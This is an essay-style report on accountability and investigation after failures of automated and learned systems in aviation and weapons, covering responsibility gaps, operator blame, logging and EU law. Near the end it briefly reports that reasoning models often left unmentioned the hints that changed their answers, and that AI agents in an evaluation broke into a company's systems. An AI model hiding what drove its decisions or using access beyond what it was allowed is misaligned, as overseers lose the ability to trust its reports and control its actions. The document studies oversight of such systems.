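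Engineers normally specify the behaviour of aviation software fully in advance, but EASA accepts that this may not be possible for a learned system. It proposes to keep the same safety standard and require additional evidence about the data, the learning process, the conditions in which the system is meant to work, and its performance after it enters service. This should preserve much of what an investigator would need, though it won't give a reviewer a readable rule for the system's behaviour.

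The levels are hard to apply to emergencies. A learned system that pulled an aircraft away from the ground while an alert pilot supervised would probably be Level 2. If the pilot fainted, the same software would be running without effective oversight, which seems to make it Level 3. EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and suggests that authorities ask whether the human role is realistic in abnormal conditions. An unconscious pilot cannot supervise, so the makers of a system meant to rescue one should have to meet the Level 3 standard from the start.

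### Does beating a champion justify deference?

Drone racing provides evidence for trusting learned software in fast flight when people are too slow to respond. Swift took about 40 milliseconds to turn what it sensed into action, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots, and its lap times were more consistent. Between Swift's races in 2022 and the Abu Dhabi event in 2025, engineers stopped using motion capture and still reached higher speeds, though on a different track.

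But the races tested a narrow skill. The drones were given the rough position of every gate, had one task and could ignore nearly everything else. The designers had also accepted a crash rate that suits a sport. Completing 88% of flights is very good for an experimental racing drone, but no regulator would accept it for an aircraft with people aboard. The Delft drone hit another drone when it had to share the course with slower ones, a situation any trainee pilot must handle.

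Human pilots also do a lot of work that a race leaves out. Pritchett says that about 20% of normal commercial flights have a technical malfunction, which pilots usually handle routinely. Those successes rarely appear in accident statistics, so a comparison that counts only pilots' errors makes the machine look better than it is. The Delft drone did cope with some faults, and once completed the course with half its images corrupted. But its engineers had built in software to reject bad images, which wasn't part of the learned controller.

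Beating human champions is also the wrong test for most emergencies in which a machine has to act first. The F-16's written rule already rescues unconscious pilots, so a learned controller would have to do better than that rule. It might, for instance by finding a way out of a canyon where a fixed roll and pull would fail. But investigators could no longer read why the controller acted, and it would have to save enough additional pilots to justify that loss. Neither a drone race nor a dogfight whose score is secret can show whether it would.

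## Who answers for a decision that no person made

After a crash, investigators can often establish what a machine did even if they can't explain why, as with a learned controller. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to make the next flight safer, but victims' families also want to know who was at fault and who will pay. People expect a review to reconstruct events, correct the system, compensate victims and assign blame, and doing one of these well can make the others harder.

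### Four jobs that interfere with each other

| Job | Who usually does it | How sure they need to be |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct events | Safety investigators | As sure as the evidence allows |
| Correct the system | Manufacturers and regulators | Sure that there is a serious risk |
| Compensate victims | Courts, insurers, companies that settle | More likely than not, in most lawsuits |
| Assign blame | Prosecutors, employers, commanders | Beyond reasonable doubt, for a crime |

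A month after the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA had good reason to act on the aircraft, though no prosecutor could yet have proved a crime. Regulators should need less proof than prosecutors, because waiting for proof of a crime leaves a dangerous system in service, and prosecuting on an engineer's suspicion would convict innocent people.

Safety investigators and courts also need the same witnesses. A pilot or programmer who expects to be prosecuted has good reason to say little, which makes the accident harder to reconstruct. International rules for civil aviation therefore separate safety investigations from blame. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the sole aim of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, and "it is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability". Courts have to do that in separate proceedings.

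The convention doesn't cover military aircraft, so the US Air Force uses its own two boards to investigate accidents. A safety board can promise witnesses confidentiality, and the Air Force keeps that board's analysis and recommendations privileged. An accident board then receives the factual evidence, questions witnesses without that promise, and publishes a report. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that the Air Force could refuse to give confidential statements to companies that an injured pilot was suing.

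The accident board's published report on the 2018 Thunderbirds crash doesn't mention the F-16's ground collision avoidance system. The safety board may well know whether the jet had the system and whether it was on, but the public can't find out.

Confidentiality is easier to justify for witness testimony than for machine data, because a frightened witness may hold back, while a flight computer records the same data whether or not they will be published. As machines make more of the decisions, the Air Force could release more of the evidence without making witnesses less candid. It would still need to protect engineers' confidentiality, because they have to explain why they chose a particular threshold.

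Correcting a system can also conflict with compensating its victims, because a company that changes a design after an accident seems to admit that the old design was bad. US federal courts generally don't let victims use a later fix to prove negligence or a defect, so that companies aren't punished for improving their systems.

Keeping the jobs apart works only if somebody does each of them. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), a paper on software development, uses Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, under which somebody has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum that can question them, judge them and impose consequences. Safety investigators don't impose consequences. In the lawsuit over Lieutenant White's death, the court couldn't do so because of secrecy, and no other forum took its place.

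### Can a learning machine leave nobody responsible?

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that we hold manufacturers and operators responsible for a machine because they can predict what it will do. They cannot predict what a learning machine will do, so in his view it is unfair to hold them responsible or liable for its actions. He argued that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap".

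The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He considered three candidates for blame. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could behave unexpectedly, the commanding officer didn't choose the target, and the machine can't suffer a punishment. Sparrow believed that a war can be fought justly only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

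Both arguments depend on how much unpredictability it takes to excuse someone. The Delft drone team couldn't have predicted every turn their controller would make, but they knew their fastest version had completed only five of its seven flights, and they raced it anyway. Anyone who took that risk with passengers aboard would be responsible for it, much as an officer who orders an artillery strike is responsible even though nobody can predict where each shell will land.

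Sparrow could reply that shells scatter around a target that a person chose, while an autonomous weapon may choose the wrong target. That difference makes the decision to deploy the weapon more serious, but a person still made that decision.

The case is harder when the makers tested carefully, the users behaved sensibly and somebody still died. Perhaps nobody deserves blame, but people also die from well-tested medicines, and we don't usually conclude that medicine is unethical. Under strict liability, a manufacturer must still compensate people harmed by a defective product, even if it wasn't careless. Matthias was therefore too pessimistic about liability, though he may be right that some deaths will leave nobody to blame.

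A responsibility gap can also open when a system does not learn. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) lists four kinds of gap: nobody can be blamed, nobody can give a moral explanation, nobody can explain the decision to the public, or nobody is in a position to prevent the harm. Patriot followed written rules, yet White's death raised at least two of these problems. The commanders blamed nobody, and secrecy prevented a full public explanation. Readable software makes it possible to find out who made a bad choice, but somebody still has to investigate and be allowed to publish the findings.

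### When the nearest person takes the blame

People sometimes blame the wrong person when an automated system fails. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that the system's operator can absorb blame the way a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. While a car's crumple zone protects the driver, a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the person closest to it, who may have had little control.

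One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Their instruments had misled them, because the water level was inferred from a tank that stayed full. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filters that set off the accident. A presidential commission described these wider problems but also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor, and the newspapers focused on human error.

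Certification can push blame in the same direction. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) quotes Elish's explanation of the Air France crash that killed 228 people in 2009. Nobody certifies how the autopilot and the pilots work together, so if the autopilot did everything its certificate required, the pilots are the only part left that can have failed.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Htin's legal commentary, *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, contrasts the consequences for the company and the safety driver. Uber reached a settlement with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The driver deserved some blame, but people are bad at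 watching a machine that nearly always works, and Uber had given her that job.

In February 2004, a man who had lost his wife and two children in the Überlingen collision killed the air traffic controller who had been on duty. Three months later, investigators published their account of the failures around the controller. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four other employees of the air traffic control company of negligent homicide.

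Elish's pattern is a tendency that not all the other cases follow. The US military punished none of the Patriot operators, and Boeing paid far more for the MAX crashes than any individual did.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked about 1,800 people in four studies to judge a mistake by a two-member team at a bank, such as discriminating against loan applicants. Participants gave the human 7 to 14 more points of responsibility, out of 100, when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person. They did this even when they imagined being the human themselves, apparently because they saw the AI as having less freedom to choose. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) similarly found that people judged a human more harshly than an AI in the same role.

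Other research seems to point the opposite way. Studies reviewed in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) found that as vehicles become more automated, people assign less responsibility to humans and more to manufacturers and the government.

These results are compatible if people blame whoever had room to choose. A driver in a fully automated car has little room, whereas a loan officer who shares a decision with an AI seems to have a lot. If so, people will blame an operator who has to approve each action, even if the operator has no way to check what they are approving. But deciding on a loan is very different from having seconds to respond to a missile, so the effect may differ in size.

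### Taking responsibility in advance

If nobody can deliberate during the emergency, perhaps someone can do it beforehand. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes "advance control directives" for autonomous weapons. She models them on the documents in which patients specify what treatment they want if they can no longer decide.

Before a mission, commanders would work with the system in trials and simulations. Engineers would slow down fast decisions so that the commanders could go through them one at a time, and speed up slow ones, such as those of a submarine drone that does almost nothing for weeks. The commanders would then authorise specific actions under set conditions and accept responsibility for them. After an incident, reviewers could compare what the system did with what the commanders had authorised.

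Rocket launches already work roughly like this, with limits that safety officials and the company agree on before the flight. Patriot's rules also existed before the war, but its crews hadn't chosen them. The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown found that the criteria for recognising a missile were far too broad for Iraq. A directive makes someone responsible only if that person understands what the system will do, knows the conditions it will face and can refuse. Somebody also has to withdraw the directive when conditions change.

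The medical comparison fits some machines better than others. A fighter pilot who leaves the ground collision system on is much like a patient who agrees in advance to treatment he may be unable to request when he needs it. A commander who signs a directive for a missile battery accepts a risk on behalf of strangers in other aircraft. Signing can make the commander accountable to them, but it doesn't mean they consented.

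Devitt acknowledges that a directive may not explain a system's new behaviour, and that it isn't yet clear whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough. Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that nobody can write down everything that should matter in a decision to use lethal force, so militaries should rely more on the trained judgement of the people who deploy these systems.

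Probably no directive can cover everything. But judgement without a written limit is hard to review, because an officer can nearly always say that the situation seemed to call for the decision. A directive could set limits and name the person who decides whether to switch the system on within them. That would leave room for judgement at the one point where there is time for it.

### Measuring what the operator added

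Reviewers still have to decide how much responsibility belongs to the operator, whoever sets the rules. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) uses a strict test, under which a person is responsible for an outcome if they had an action available that would have prevented it no matter what anyone else did. An unconscious pilot is not responsible, because they could not act. The test ignores what people know, so the crew that shot down the Tornado count as responsible because they could have held their fire, even though everything they could see indicated that a missile was coming.

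Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure something else, which is how much the operator's choices add to the machine's recommendations. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible result. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that always turns out the same way has an entropy of 0. Let Y be the machine's recommendation and X the operator's choice, which determines what happens. Then

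human share = H(X | Y) / H(X) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

H(X | Y) is the uncertainty left about the operator's choice once you know the machine's recommendation, and H(X, Y) is the joint entropy of the choice and the recommendation. The share is 0 if the operator always does what the machine recommends, and 1 if knowing the recommendation doesn't help you predict what the operator will do.

In this invented example, a battery's computer classifies 1,000 objects and recommends firing at 100 of them. An operator has to approve every shot and never fires without a recommendation. The table compares an operator who refuses one recommendation with another who refuses 30.

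| Invented example | Refuses 1 of 100 | Refuses 30 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| H(X, Y) | 0.477 bits | 0.557 bits |
| H(Y) | 0.469 bits | 0.469 bits |
| H(X) | 0.466 bits | 0.366 bits |
| Human share | 1.7% | 24% |

On paper, both operators have complete control, since nothing fires without them. But the first one's approval adds almost nothing to the recommendation.

In Douer and Meyer's model of a weapon, the human share falls below 20% once the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects. They also found that the share is the same whether the operator is in the loop or on it, provided that time doesn't matter. This result therefore applies poorly to a crew with only a few seconds to act in an emergency.

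The model assumes that operators are rational and know how good the machine is. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the model in two laboratory experiments and found that it predicted people's behaviour well, except that people who were bad at the task relied too little on a machine that was much better than they were.

A low share of refusals doesn't prove that the operator was careless. An expert who checks every recommendation against independent evidence and agrees with nearly all of them gets the same score as someone who presses the button without looking. An operator who refuses 30 recommendations at random gets the same score as one who refuses the right 30. And if the single refusal in the first column saved a friendly aircraft, requiring the operator's approval was worthwhile even though the operator refused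 only 1.7% of recommendations.

The measure is also an average over many decisions, so investigators can't calculate it for one accident. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, therefore propose a different approach to single events. If the machine acted alone, the human share of responsibility is zero. If a person made the final choice, reviewers should ask how much that person's own information shaped their view of the situation, and how reasonable the choice was given what the person knew.

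It is fairly clear that the soldiers who shot down the Tornado got almost all their information from Patriot, and that firing was a reasonable response to it. Both points are reasons to look less at the crew and more at whoever designed, tested and set up the battery. The measure can't divide responsibility among those people, because it assigns everything that isn't the operator's to the machine.

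### How little a good record can prove

Reviewers also have to judge whether a system is reliable, and they often have very few cases. If a system has worked n times without failing, the highest failure rate f that is still reasonably compatible with that record solves

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

At that failure rate, a system would have only a 5% chance of such a perfect run. Statisticians call it the 95% upper bound.

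| Record | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1,670 F-16 test recoveries, all independent | 0.18% |
| The same tests, counted as 103 flights | 2.9% |
| One Autoland landing | 95% |

The single Autoland activation is thus compatible with a success rate as low as 5%. Garmin's tests of the system give reason to expect a higher rate, but the Colorado landing adds little to that evidence.

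The F-16 result looks much stronger, but it assumes that each recovery was an independent trial. If a hidden fault would have spoiled every recovery on the same flight, there were only 103 independent trials, and the bound is 16 times higher. The calculation also assumes that the engineers would have noticed every failure and that the software didn't change in ways that mattered.

The most important assumption is that the tests resembled real emergencies. Test pilots were awake, expected the recovery and flew a jet in good working order. If an electrical fault like the one that disabled the system in South Korea in 2023 occurred in one real emergency in 50, the failure rate would be at least 2%, more than ten times the bound from the tests. Test flights in jets without the fault would not reveal this, however many were flown.

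Failures are more informative than successes. The first MAX crash showed that one bad sensor could set off MCAS repeatedly, though not how often MCAS would go wrong. Review is therefore much better at finding flaws than at proving that none remain.

### What the record has to contain

To find a flaw, investigators need the inputs the system received, including any it ignored. On the MAX, the recorder also stored the reading from the sensor that MCAS didn't use, so investigators could see that the other sensor was wrong. They also need to know what the crew saw and when. Without that information, the public still can't tell whether the King Air's pilots had a chance to stop Autoland from taking over.

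The record should also identify the exact version of the software and its settings. The settings matter because the order to ready a Patriot launcher, which was harmless in one mode, was fatal in another. For a learned controller, the version includes every weight in the network.

Logs less often include the option that the system didn't take. If a computer pulls a jet up at 8,760 feet, a reviewer checking whether it acted too early needs its prediction of what would have happened if it had waited another second. If the system should have acted but didn't, the reviewer needs to know which condition stopped it. A log that starts only when the system takes over won't show this. Engineers can instead record continuously, overwrite old data, and save the last few minutes whenever something unusual happens, such as a hard manoeuvre or an override.

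Somebody must then protect the data from damage and tampering. Crash-proof memory protects against damage. To expose tampering, each entry can include a digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so that changing an entry breaks the chain. The company could still rewrite the whole chain undetected unless an outside body holds a copy of the latest fingerprint. Even then, the chain can't reveal whether an entry was false when it was first recorded.

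Whoever reads the recorded data should be independent too. DeBardeleben (2026) argues in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that the process that proposes an action shouldn't be the only one to approve and audit it. He is writing about AI agents that operate computer systems, but the same applies to companies that investigate their own rockets. Independent investigators will often still need the manufacturer's help, as the German investigators did with the Tupolev's damaged memory chip.

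Unlike the systems on the aircraft and missile batteries described so far, some newer AI systems can write out reasons for what they do, but these may not be an accurate record of the decision. Ong, Merle and colleagues warn doctors in *Flight rules for clinical AI* that such justifications may not reflect valid reasoning. Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints about the answer to questions and looked at cases in which a model changed its answer to match the hint. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 only 39%.

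Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better. Still, an investigator should test a system's stated reasons, for instance by removing the stated reason from the input and checking whether the action changes. The log of what the system did is more reliable evidence. In July 2026, after AI agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into the company Hugging Face, its staff reconstructed roughly 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to DeBardeleben.

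### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these requirements law for systems it classifies as high-risk. These systems must automatically log events that help identify risks and monitor how the systems work. The companies that make them and the organisations that use them must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months.

Makers must also design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, including by understanding a system's limits, noticing when they rely on it too much, and overriding or stopping it. Users must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

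After a serious incident, the maker normally has 15 days to report it to the authorities, 10 if somebody has died and two if the incident seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The maker must also investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it must not change the system in a way that could affect a later search for the causes. This helps prevent a quick fix from destroying evidence.

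Most of this isn't yet in force. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists by name, such as running critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The reporting duty concerns only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before those dates.

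Htin objects that laws like this require a human overseer without ensuring that the person can do the job. This criticism is a little too broad, because the Act does require oversight that suits the system's risks and autonomy. But the Act includes no test of whether an overseer has enough time or independent information, both of which the Patriot crews lacked.

Nearly every system described so far would also fall outside the Act. It excludes AI used only for military purposes, such as the AI in fighters and missile batteries. Civil aircraft are largely governed by aviation law, although the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new aviation rules for AI. The Act's definition of AI isn't meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people, such as TCAS or MCAS.

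The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, may reach further because it covers software of every kind. A court must presume a defect, or its link to the harm, if victims can show that it is likely and the case is so technical that they would find it excessively difficult to prove. The company can then try to prove otherwise, and Htin points out that its logs could be part of that evidence. A company with poor records would be in a weak position, whereas in the Patriot lawsuit the missing evidence helped the manufacturer.
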